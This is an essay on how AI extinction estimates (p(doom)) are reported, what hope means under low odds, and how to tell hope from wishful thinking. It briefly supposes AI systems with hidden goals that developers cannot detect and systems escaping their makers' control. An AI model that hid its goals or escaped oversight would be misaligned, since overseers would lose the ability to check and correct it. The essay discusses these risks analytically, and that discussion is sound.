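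Listeners may also misunderstand what kind of statement an estimate is. Cosmos Institute describes a financial strategist who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century, and it expects that the average viewer took this as a measurement of the danger. Other people took the September posts as a threat, judging by the title of an essay about them by the computer scientist Cal Newport (Newport, *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*).

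### Attention, identity and marketing

Forecasters can benefit from a forecast whether or not it is accurate. Harford points out that people make some predictions as small talk, some to get attention, and some to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, advertised his successes heavily, although his methods didn't work especially well. Harford also retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026) about an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. The king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, and the astrologer saved himself by answering that he would die three days before the king.

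Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people a high estimate may be partly a marketing strategy. Investors can take a warning that a technology could kill everyone as a sign that it is extremely powerful. Coxon denied in his post that he was part of a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is a good answer in his own case. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but he has also said publicly that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which would be unusual marketing.

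People on both sides say the numbers are badges of identity. Yudkowsky, in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading "AI timelines" (guesses about when human-level AI will arrive) at parties, and they then started trading p(doom), which he thinks fills the same psychological role. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* imagines AI researchers introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "an over 10% guy", and compares the exercise to a late-night argument in a student dormitory. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, also think a high figure can show commitment to the cause. Some people, including Carlsmith and Hendrycks, have changed their estimates, which is a point in their favour, although members of a group can change their minds together.

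A speaker's bad motive doesn't make an estimate wrong, but it matters more when the speaker gives no reasons, because listeners then have only the speaker's honesty and judgement to rely on. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and objects that experts back it with their reputations instead of data. Talking Points Memo is almost as harsh about the numbers, but it warns sceptics against dismissing the people who give them and takes seriously their report that AI systems often do things their makers didn't intend.

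### What vague words and silence hide

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved that wording, what odds they had meant. They had not noticed that they disagreed, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The word "could" is even vaguer. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 90% can agree that AI could kill everyone. Readers of Coxon's post had to guess where in that range his former colleagues stood, though Hubinger's number at least gave them one colleague's estimate.

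Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their fear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, according to Scribner. Even people who think this estimate is worthless as a forecast may want to know it, because it affects how they judge his decision to keep building AI. A regulator could reasonably ask him what he is doing about a danger he considers so likely.

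Talking Points Memo agrees with the AI critic Gary Marcus that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe starting. An AI researcher's guess about engineered diseases, for example, may be no better than anyone else's. The researcher can still share the estimate, though the public has good reason to doubt it.

Harford's better objection is that even an accurate number can be useless. He describes planners at a mainframe maker who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether customers would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been exactly right without helping the company. Likewise, a government that knew the chance of AI catastrophe was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard laboratories that make DNA or inspect the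 training of AI models. Anyone who reports an estimate therefore also needs to report how the person who gave it thinks the catastrophe would happen.

### How audiences respond

In March 2026 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a short talk at Harvard about their book and then answered questions for most of an hour. Many came from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same survey questions before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares was therefore helping to measure his own persuasiveness. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

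The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterwards, but most people didn't change their answer. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. If each answer counts as the middle of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median shows a larger rise, of 20 points, because it can move only from one wide range to the next.

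| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The talk changed newcomers' estimates the most. Their confidence in those estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people felt they understood the subject better. But the gain is slightly worrying, because one might expect an hour on a question that divides experts to leave a newcomer less sure. The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten, so it could easily be chance.

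The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic speak, so some people may have raised their estimates because of the mood in the room. They also didn't check weeks later whether the change had lasted.

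Shendruk mainly objects that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. One of her examples is an 86-year-old woman who lost nearly $1 million to criminals using fake videos of Canada's prime minister. The AI Incident Database, a public record of such harms and near misses, lists more than 1,600 incidents. Harford worries that AI also draws attention away from other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics.

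The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first of these claims in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more.

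This is strong evidence that one kind of worry doesn't displace the other in a reader's mind. Distraction could still happen in newspapers and legislatures, which have limited front-page space and limited days to debate AI. The experiments didn't test that, or Harford's point about nuclear war.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of a preventable disaster may lead people to act and so change the outcome. In March 2020 epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything. Britain locked down a week later, and far fewer people died in that wave. Some critics then called the estimate a blunder, although it applied only if nobody acted.

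Suppose the risk from AI would be 20% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast alarms governments enough to cut the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 20% lowers the risk to 10% and looks alarmist, while one who publishes 10% lowers it to 15% and looks complacent. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is about 13.3%, because 20 minus half of 13.3 is about 13.3.

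In this example the accurate forecast leaves the world in more danger than the exaggerated one, so a worried forecaster has a motive to exaggerate. She can avoid the dilemma by publishing a conditional estimate, such as "20% if governments do nothing new", which doesn't become wrong when they act.

A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if people keep working to prevent it and 60% if they give up, and that they will give up if they hear any figure above 50%. A published forecast of either 5% or 60% would then be accurate, but a forecaster would have an excellent reason to publish 5%, because that would keep the risk low.

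People who give high estimates mostly hope for precaution, as Sundar Pichai's remark about humanity rallying suggests. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker feared that people would respond with resignation. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes his main evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the bleak outlook was a reason to concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. The survey shows that the two attitudes go together, but not that forecasts cause either. Concentrating on loved ones also doesn't rule out public action, since someone can look after her family and vote for a climate treaty.

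The Harvard audience didn't become resigned, at least that evening. As their estimates of the risk rose, the share who strongly agreed that it should be a global priority went from 73% to 85%. But they had come to hear a speaker who thinks people can still prevent the catastrophe, and a bare number in a headline might have a different effect.

The reaction to the September warnings also looked more like precaution. The Los Angeles Times reported that policymakers from Washington to Sacramento were racing to impose new rules, and The Irish Times reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had backed calls to slow the pace of development. The Hugging Face hack had alarmed people only weeks earlier, so nobody can say how much of the reaction was due to Hubinger's number.

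Véliz thinks that panic over such forecasts raises the risk. Frightened people may be paralysed, or they may give more power to people who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. For example, a public that believes extinction is close might let one company or government control the most powerful AI. Many definitions of existential catastrophe include permanent control by a few people. Whether Véliz is right depends partly on what people hear along with the number. If a forecast comes with a specific measure, such as independent testing, frightened people can demand that measure instead of turning to someone who promises to protect them.

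### Rewriting a bare claim

The claim that reached many readers was "There's a 10% chance AI kills us all by 2030". Using only Hubinger's two posts, a reporter could have written this instead:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 at more than 10%. He considers the risk from present models low but worries about future AI that improves itself.

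Even a headline has room for most of this: "Anthropic researcher sees more than 10% chance future AI kills everyone within ten years". The reporter would have to ask Hubinger for the rest, including what he expects governments to do and what would change his mind. An imaginary forecaster who had thought about all of it might say:

> I think there is about a 12% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036. That comes from a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence early enough, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone by that date if they do. Both figures assume that governments regulate AI about as much as they do now. I think any total between 3% and 30% is reasonable. This is my judgement, because I have no past cases or tested model to go on. My main reason is that developers can't reliably check the goals of a very capable system. I would lower my estimate to about 5% if independent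 testers could consistently find hidden goals that other researchers had planted in advanced models. I would raise it to about 25% if AI were improving itself faster than people could check the results.

A listener who thinks the risk is 2% can now tell her whether he doubts the 60%, the 20% or her assumption about governments.

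## What hope is, and why it does not need good odds

A forecaster who puts the chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036 at 12% can hope that it won't happen, and few people would find that odd. On the usual philosophical definition of hope, she could also put the chance at 90%, believe that number, and still hope, though some people would suspect that she had given up hope or didn't believe the number.

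### Wanting an outcome and thinking it possible

Philosophers call this definition the standard account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes two versions from the 1960s. R. S. Downie wrote in 1963 that a person who hopes for an outcome must desire it, and that the outcome must be physically possible, which includes improbable outcomes but excludes certain ones. J. P. Day wrote in 1969 that to hope for something is to wish for it and to think it has some probability, "however small".

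A person who wants humanity to avoid an AI catastrophe can therefore hope for that at any p(doom) above 0% and below 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.99%, can still hope. Strictly speaking, Marc Andreessen can't, because he has put the probability at zero and so isn't uncertain about the outcome. At 100%, a person can only wish, as people sometimes wish they had been born to different parents.

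Chignell's *The Focus Theory of Hope* (2022) would also allow Andreessen to hope. Chignell says he hopes Pythagoras's theorem will stay true, though he is certain it will. He thinks such a hope is odd only when announced, because listeners would assume there was some doubt.

Optimism, unlike hope, needs good odds under the encyclopedia's main definition, in which an optimist wants an outcome and believes it is more likely than not. By that definition, someone can be optimistic about avoiding catastrophe only if her p(doom) is below 50%. The encyclopedia also gives a looser sense, in which an optimist thinks the outcome is more likely than other people do on the evidence, so someone whose p(doom) is 60% is an optimist among colleagues at 95%.

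The uncertainty that makes hope possible also makes fear possible. Descartes thought that hope and anxiety always accompany each other, and Seneca compared them to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him. Seneca advised giving up both and attending to the present. Someone who keeps her hope can expect to keep some fear too, even if she puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%.

People can also hope about things that are already settled, for example that a friend did not suffer before he died. Whether anyone can reliably control a superintelligence may be partly settled in the same way. If so, a researcher who hopes that control is easy is hoping about a fact that effort cannot change.

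Psychologists often define hope more narrowly. In Charles Snyder's theory, the most influential in the field, hope is people's sense that they can reach their goals and can find ways to do so. A woman who wants humanity to survive, thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, and sees nothing she can do about it would have hope in Downie's sense but would probably score low on Snyder's scale for that goal.

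### Two people at 50%

Suppose Ruth and Sam both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 50%, and both badly want humanity to avoid one. Ruth hopes it will, while Sam despairs. If this is possible, the standard account of hope must be missing something, because it implies that either both of them hope or neither does.

The philosopher Ariel Meirav made this objection in 2009 with a story about a lottery ticket, which Milona quotes in *Finding Hope*. A man comes home excited about his ticket. His wife agrees that the chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand and wants the money as much as he does, but she is unmoved. The story stipulates that their desires are equal, but in real life nobody could measure whether Ruth wants survival exactly as much as Sam does, so some cases that look like this one may just be differences in desire. Still, most philosophers who write about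 hope now accept the objection and have looked for what else hope requires.

Luc Bovens thinks that to hope for something, a person must want it, think it possible, and spend time picturing what it would be like, which he calls mental imaging. Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, imagines a fan of the singer Lana Del Rey who would like her to perform nearby and thinks that she might, but hardly ever thinks about it. He doesn't count this as hope. By the same reasoning, someone who says in a survey that the chance of AI catastrophe is 50%, would prefer to avoid it, and soon forgets the question is not hoping that it will be avoided.

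Bovens says that people who hope something bad won't happen imagine a way it could be avoided. Ruth might picture a treaty, years of uneventful inspections, and her daughter's graduation in 2045. Bovens thinks this is useful because people who picture a way to avoid the bad outcome sometimes notice a real one. But Sam can picture the same graduation and feel worse, so picturing a good outcome seems to explain how hope differs from indifference better than it explains how hope differs from despair.

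Meirav argues in *The nature of hope* (2009) that hope includes an attitude towards an external factor on which the outcome depends. Two sailors may give themselves the same chance of surviving a voyage, but the one who believes that the gods are on her side has hope, while the one who sees the gods and the weather as hostile or indifferent has none. For AI, the external factors include governments, companies, and how hard the technology is to control. Ruth may see governments as basically on humanity's side, while Sam sees them as indifferent.

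But if Sam expects governments to do nothing, his 50% should already reflect that. Any remaining difference between him and Ruth must be a feeling about governments that doesn't affect the odds. Critics also point out that someone can hope for a good result from a thoroughly corrupt political system. Similarly, Ruth could think every AI company is reckless and still hope.

Adrienne Martin starts from two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of a drug that has a 1% chance of helping them. They want a cure equally and both hope for one, but Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess is motivated by the slim chance. Stonestreet's review of Martin's 2014 book *How We Hope* explains that, in Martin's view, Bess treats the 1% chance as licence to plan, daydream and feel cheerful, and her desire for a cure as a reason to do so. She must still believe the chance is 1% if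 that is what the evidence supports.

On Martin's account, Ruth and Sam disagree about what 50% permits. Ruth may think it good enough for starting a ten-year research project or having a child, and Sam may not. The number can't settle this, because it also depends on what else each of them wants from life. (When such a hope is justified is a further question.)

Stonestreet's main doubt about Martin's account concerns a patient who says "I can't help hoping". He seems to hope while believing that the odds don't license it, which the account has trouble explaining. Sam might likewise decide that 50% is too bleak for hope, then notice that every piece of good news about AI safety relieves him. Chignell quotes a similar observation by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who could feel indifferent about a match until his disappointment at the result showed him which side he had hoped would win.

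*Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit, 2004) compares hope with precaution. People renovating a house often hear that they should plan to spend $110,000 if the builder quotes $100,000. They can act on the higher figure without believing it, because an overrun would be bad and a fixed assumption saves them from changing their plans whenever the price of timber moves. Pettit thinks the serious kind of hope works similarly, but with an optimistic assumption. A person acts as if the outcome she wants has a good chance, because acting on her real estimate might make her lose heart and stop trying.

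Suppose Ruth works on AI safety. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe might fall to 45% after an encouraging test and rise to 60% after the next model comes out. If her effort changed with each new estimate, she would get little done, so she works every day as if she had a good chance of succeeding. She can't go as far as assuming that humanity is sure to survive, because then she would have no reason to work on the problem. And a government deciding whether halting AI development is worthwhile still needs her real estimate, not the assumption she works under.

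Martin objects that hopeful people usually look at the actual odds and think them good enough to try, rather than acting as if the odds were better. Her description seems to fit Ruth better at 50%, which is a respectable chance for most things people attempt. Pettit's fits better at 95%, where someone who thought about her real estimate all day might well give up.

Chignell thinks the difference between hope and despair is in what people focus on. His example is two prisoners, Andy and Red, based on characters in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. They want to escape equally badly, and both put the chance at one in a million. When Andy thinks of escaping, he focuses on the fact that it is possible. Red focuses on how unlikely it is, and in Chignell's terms the improbability "swamps" the possibility for him. So Andy hopes and Red despairs, though each has days when he thinks like the other.

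At 50%, Ruth mostly thinks of survival as something that could happen, while Sam mostly thinks of how easily it could fail to. Chignell believes that people have some control over which of these they focus on, so Sam might come to hope without lowering his estimate. People who study disasters for a living are harder to classify. Chignell describes a father who hopes that his children will live to eighty but thinks about it only when something like climate change threatens their future. The father still counts as hopeful because he is disposed to see their long lives as possible in ordinary circumstances. Chignell admits that those circumstances are tricky to specify, and they are especially tricky to specify for someone who reads about AI risk every day.

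Michael Milona thinks the standard account needs only a small repair. The belief that the outcome is possible has to influence the desire directly, by changing what the person does, notices and feels. He describes a sports fan who concedes that her team has a chance but believes it will lose, and can't bring herself to watch. Her despair comes from believing the team will lose, and her belief that it has a chance doesn't affect her. Sam may be like her. He says 50% when asked, but the thought that affects his life is "we aren't going to make it". The fan wouldn't be far wrong to treat a 2% chance as zero, but Sam is treating 50% as zero, a mistake he could notice and correct.

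Some philosophers also describe a hope that isn't for any particular outcome. Gabriel Marcel's example is an invalid who stops hoping to be well by a certain date and realises that all is not necessarily lost if there is no cure. Martin discusses Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, who kept faith that his people would find a new way to live well as their life of hunting and warfare became impossible, though he couldn't imagine what that new way would be. People might keep this kind of hope after permanently losing control to AI, if they survived. It is harder to see how they could keep it if extinction were certain, except as a hope about the years they had left.

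### One minus p(doom)

The forecaster who gives 12% to extinction by September 2036 leaves 88% for everything else, which covers more than AI turning out well. It includes futures in which AI progress stalls, in which a few people get rich and most are worse off, and in which nobody builds superintelligence. It also includes disasters unrelated to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

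Suppose Priya considers three possible long-term futures, and values a catastrophe at 0, a mixed future at 10, and a flourishing one at 100. In the mixed future, people survive and keep control but achieve little of what they could have. The first column of percentages in the table gives her present estimates. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough that lets people reliably check what an AI wants, and the last two columns give her estimates with and without it.

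| Outcome | Value | Now | After a breakthrough | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Mixed | 10 | 50% | 35% | 55% |
| Flourishing | 100 | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| **Expected value** | | **35** | **63.5** | **25.5** |

Priya's p(doom) is 20%, but she gives only 30% to a good future, because the other 50% goes to the mixed outcome. Someone else with the same p(doom) could give 75% to the mixed outcome and 5% to flourishing, for an expected value of only 12.5. A third person might have twice Priya's p(doom), at 40%, but give 10% to the mixed outcome and 50% to flourishing, for an expected value of 51.

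Priya's p(doom) also depends on how she defines catastrophe. If the mixed outcome is permanent and people achieve only 10% of what they could have, it arguably counts as an existential catastrophe, which would raise her p(doom) from 20% to 70%. One minus p(doom) would then equal her chance of a good future, 30%.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes the term "existential hope" for the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. An existential catastrophe is the reverse, an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. The paper's examples include the origin of life and an escape from a worldwide dictatorship that had seemed likely to last forever.

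Priya's breakthrough would raise the expected value by about 80%, from 35 to 63.5. If that is enough to count as "much more", and no other such event is possible, existential hope in her example is 25%. This differs from her 30% chance of flourishing because the future could still go badly after the breakthrough, or people could flourish without it.

Existential hope, like existential risk, is a chance, not a state of mind. Sam could agree with Priya's 25% and despair. Ruth could put existential hope at 1% and still hope, because the standard account of hope sets no minimum probability.

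Cotton-Barratt and Ord want people to pursue eucatastrophes as well as prevent catastrophes. How much this matters depends on what a mixed future is worth. With Priya's values, moving ten percentage points of probability from catastrophe to the mixed outcome adds only 1 unit of expected value, while moving ten points from mixed to flourishing adds 9. If she valued the mixed future at 80, because billions of people would be alive in it, the same changes would add 8 units and 2 units. Two people can agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether to work to prevent disaster or to make a good future better.

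### What forecasters expect AI to improve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers from June and July 2026, when the panel also forecast AI's benefits. The table gives the median expert's forecasts for the same slow and rapid scenarios that the panel used for risks.

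| Measure | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

If progress is rapid, the experts also expect advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, would grow by close to 6%. Some respondents thought robots would take the manufacturing jobs through which poor countries have usually become richer.

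Growth of 5% a year is high by historical standards but much lower than some economists have assumed. Charles Jones's model of whether to run a dangerous AI used 10% a year. The panel's median expert gives only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow that fast in 2050, even with rapid progress. With 5% growth, the break-even risk in Jones's model falls from about 1.7% a year to about 0.8%.

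For the same rapid scenario, the experts estimated a 10% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. This is consistent with a median of 95 years, because a 10% chance of disaster hardly moves the median. Quoting only the 95 years therefore leaves out the risk.

Forecasters don't expect AI to make people feel much better about their lives. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The world average is 5.44 and has barely moved in over a decade. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI improves. Many forecasters noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor Covid-19 had shifted the average much. Others expected that few people would share in the new wealth, or that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose. On these forecasts, someone who hopes that AI will cure diseases has better odds than someone who hopes it will make people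 happier.

In an earlier survey, from April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

| Share who expect AI to make people | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
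| better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% |
| better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | 36.9% |
| worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% |

These percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities of a good outcome. If every expert thought a good effect was 55% likely, they might all answer "positive". An expert could also be optimistic about the survey's 20-year period and still worry about 2060.

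The panel also estimated how big AI's effect on the world would be by 2040, whether good or bad. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture, and 11% to the rise of humans. The last comparison may not be encouraging, because the rise of humans harmed many other large animals.

### Why large hopes seem fragile

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that hope is more fragile than fear, because a good outcome often needs many things to go well, while a bad one may need only one thing to go wrong. When a person considers only the next day of her own life, her hopes and fears are about equal, because bad outcomes are rare. As she considers longer periods and more of the world, her fears grow faster than her hopes. Knowing more makes this worse, since every new technology or institution she learns about could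 also fail. Hanson thinks fear of AI is close to an extreme case, because AI might affect everything that matters and most of what people publish about it is worry, often without a concrete scenario.

He accepts that the money invested in AI shows great hopes. One reader replied that these hopes have crowded out the fears, since companies are spending more than a trillion dollars on them. Another said that the hack of Hugging Face was not abstract, and that people had predicted such an incident.

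Hanson's argument combines two claims with different implications for p(doom). If good outcomes really need many things to go right, people should be more afraid as the scale grows. But if fears multiply only because well-informed people can think of more ways for things to fail, the number of fears is poor evidence of danger.

The claim about requirements also depends on how one describes the future. In Joe Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe happens only if six things all happen, so it is avoided if any one of them doesn't. Hanson's description fits better if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, as when one company loses control of a superintelligence that nobody can stop, while Carlsmith's fits better if people can notice most failures and recover from them.

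Hope doesn't require a robust outcome, so on the standard account someone can accept everything Hanson says and keep hoping. His observation may matter more to Chignell's account. A person who reads about AI finds many detailed descriptions of disaster and few of success, so the dangers will probably stand out when she thinks about the future. She could despair as a result, without having learned anything that should change her estimate.

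## Telling reasonable hope from wishful thinking

Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more likely because you want it. People can become more hopeful about AI, or more despairing, without learning anything new. The same danger may seem half as likely after a holiday and a reassuring podcast. Wishful thinking tends to feel like noticing good news, so people need some way to tell the difference.

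### Two tests

The belief test is whether you would give the same estimate if you wanted the opposite outcome, and the action test is whether your hope leads you to make a useful effort or takes the place of one.

Suppose Daniel, Leah and Owen each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 30%. Daniel sleeps badly for a week, reads an encouraging article about safety research, and lowers his estimate to 10%. Leah keeps hers at 30%. She works for a member of parliament and spends two evenings a week drafting a rule that would make AI companies report any system that escapes their control. Owen also keeps his at 30%, decides that nothing matters any more, and stops voting and saving money.

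Daniel probably can't imagine wanting a catastrophe, but he can imagine not wanting to look foolish after telling all his friends to expect one. Would the article still have moved him from 30% to 10%? That change lowers the odds of catastrophe from 3:7 to 1:9, a factor of nearly four. It is justified only if he would be nearly four times as likely to come across the article in a world heading for safety as in one heading for catastrophe, and safety researchers publish encouraging results in both. Equally strong bad news should have raised his estimate from 30% to about 62%, and he would probably have found reasons to resist that.

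People can fail the belief test even if they judge every article they read correctly. Suppose Daniel comes across five reassuring articles and five alarming ones, and each should change the odds by a factor of 1.5. If he reads all ten, they cancel out and his estimate stays at 30%. If he reads only the reassuring ones, it falls to about 5%.

Gowers, who feared what a 30% estimate would oblige him to do, describes avoiding the subject in this way. He put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, much as he had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. When he finally opened the book on AI, he finished it within 24 hours. He now thinks his earlier arguments against the risk were the first that come to mind, and that people who had thought about it properly could easily answer them.

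High estimates need the same check. Owen may be attached to his 30% because it excuses him from making an effort. Dahlgren, in *Reasons for optimism in technical AI safety*, warns that spending all day imagining failures, among colleagues who do the same, almost certainly affects safety researchers' judgement. Failing the check doesn't make an estimate false, though. Daniel's 10% may be closer to the truth than Leah's 30%, but he would need a better reason to hold it.

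Even if Owen passes the belief test, he fails the action test, because he behaves as if 30% were 100%. By his own estimate, there is a 70% chance that 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, in which case he will have no pension. Daniel also fails if his new estimate lets him stop thinking about AI. Leah passes even if her rule never becomes law, because the test is about what she does with her hope, not whether she succeeds. A hospital patient who hopes AI turns out well but does nothing about it should also pass, because she isn't neglecting anything she could have done.

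The investor Albert Wenger sorts people in much the same way. In *Existential Risk* (2026), he writes that most people suppress thoughts of such dangers, others are overwhelmed, and a few can keep the danger in mind and make plans. He came to this view through climate change. He and his wife supported the protest group Extinction Rebellion, which fell well short of its target of mobilising 3% of the population. He now funds research on ways to cool the planet, invests in energy companies, and accepts that things will get much worse before they get better. The action test is easier to pass for someone with money to invest, but what Leah does with her evenings also counts.

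### The case for hope

Hope is most useful when the outcome depends on what the hopeful person does. Bovens thinks picturing success gives people the resolve to keep going. Fear can also motivate people, and some work better from it. He recommends a balance, because too much hope leaves people daydreaming and too much fear paralyses them.

He also points out that hoping you can jump a creek makes you more likely to clear it, while hoping for sunshine at Sunday's picnic doesn't affect the weather. He thinks wishful thinking comes partly from treating the picnic like the creek. Hope doesn't affect how hard it is to control a superintelligence, just as it doesn't affect the weather. Whether governments inspect the companies trying to build one is more like the creek, except that many people have to act together.

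The political theorist Catriona McKinnon uses a similar example in *Climate Change* (2014). A climber at a crevasse has committed herself to going on but doubts that she can make the jump. If she believes she can, her odds improve. This is a good argument for confidence once she has decided to jump. But while she is still choosing between jumping and walking round, overconfidence could kill her, so she needs to base that choice on her real estimate of her chances.

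McKinnon argues mainly against the thought "nothing I do will make any difference". She borrows the philosopher Shelly Kagan's case of a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which seems to add too little current for the victim to notice. All thousand together cause terrible pain, so at least one switch must make a noticeable difference. McKinnon reasons that one person's greenhouse gas emissions could be like that switch, so it is at least possible that cutting them matters, and that hope requires only this possibility.

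Leah would want to know how likely her work is to make a difference, not just that it could. Suppose it has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting the reporting rule passed, and the rule would cut the risk from 30% to 29%. Her work then reduces the risk by one in ten million, which for eight billion people is 800 lives on average. Her figures could easily be a hundred times too generous, but the work would still be worth some evenings. She would do better to stay at home only if the rule made AI more dangerous.

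Another discouraging thought is that people aren't capable of cooperating. McKinnon replies with the philosopher David Estlund's definition of ability, which says you can do something if you would tend to succeed if you tried and didn't give up. By that definition, people who can't bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it, even if everyone else has the same weakness. An AI company that says it can't stop because of the race is often able to stop but unwilling to. It has a stronger case if it says it can't make its rivals stop, since it might fail at that however hard it tried.

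The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf makes the political case for hope in his 2022 book *Mobilizing Hope*. *Hope, Pessimism, and the Shape of a Just Climate Future* (Lenzi, 2023) reports that he concludes from the American civil rights movement that a mass movement on climate needs hope to counter self-interest and fossil fuel lobbying. He also thinks such a movement has to offer something good, such as greater prosperity for working people. A campaign to slow AI might likewise need to offer benefits besides survival.

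But people can hope for incompatible things. Lenzi points out that some theorists draw hope from things that make others pessimistic. Moellendorf's hope relies on economic growth, for example, while McKinnon doubts that societies should pursue it indefinitely. Similarly, one person may hope that the most careful AI company stays ahead, while another may think that its efforts to stay ahead make the race dangerous.

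### The case against hope

Hope can make a bad situation bearable enough that nobody changes it. In one of Bovens's examples, someone hopes that a mark on her skin is harmless and so never has a doctor look at it. A manager at an AI company who hopes that the next model will pass its safety tests may likewise never ask what the company will do if it fails. The philosopher Adrienne Martin, describing her planned book *Wanting to pull clouds*, connects even genuine hope, based on no lies or misconceptions, with passivity, inattention and excuse-making.

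Hope can also draw people to comforting plans. Suppose a planner thinks humanity is lost unless the leading companies cooperate, so she assumes they will. She then assumes that tests would catch a dangerous system and that there would be a year's warning, because she is sure her plan fails otherwise. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 2.7% chance that all three are true. Even if her plan would cut the risk by 80% in that case, it cuts the risk by only about 2% on average. A duller plan that cuts the risk by 10% in 40% of cases averages 4%, about twice as much. Yudkowsky warned against this habit in 2022, arguing that people who allow themselves one convenient assumption rarely stop at one, and soon end up planning for a world nothing like the real one.

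The most serious objection to hope is that it excuses people who impose risks on others. Bovens retells how the economist Paul Samuelson offered his colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred, because his chance of losing money would then be less than one in 2,000. Bovens thinks the colleague should have taken the single toss too, since its average gain was $50. Bovens also thinks hope helps people accept good gambles by drawing their attention to what they could win.

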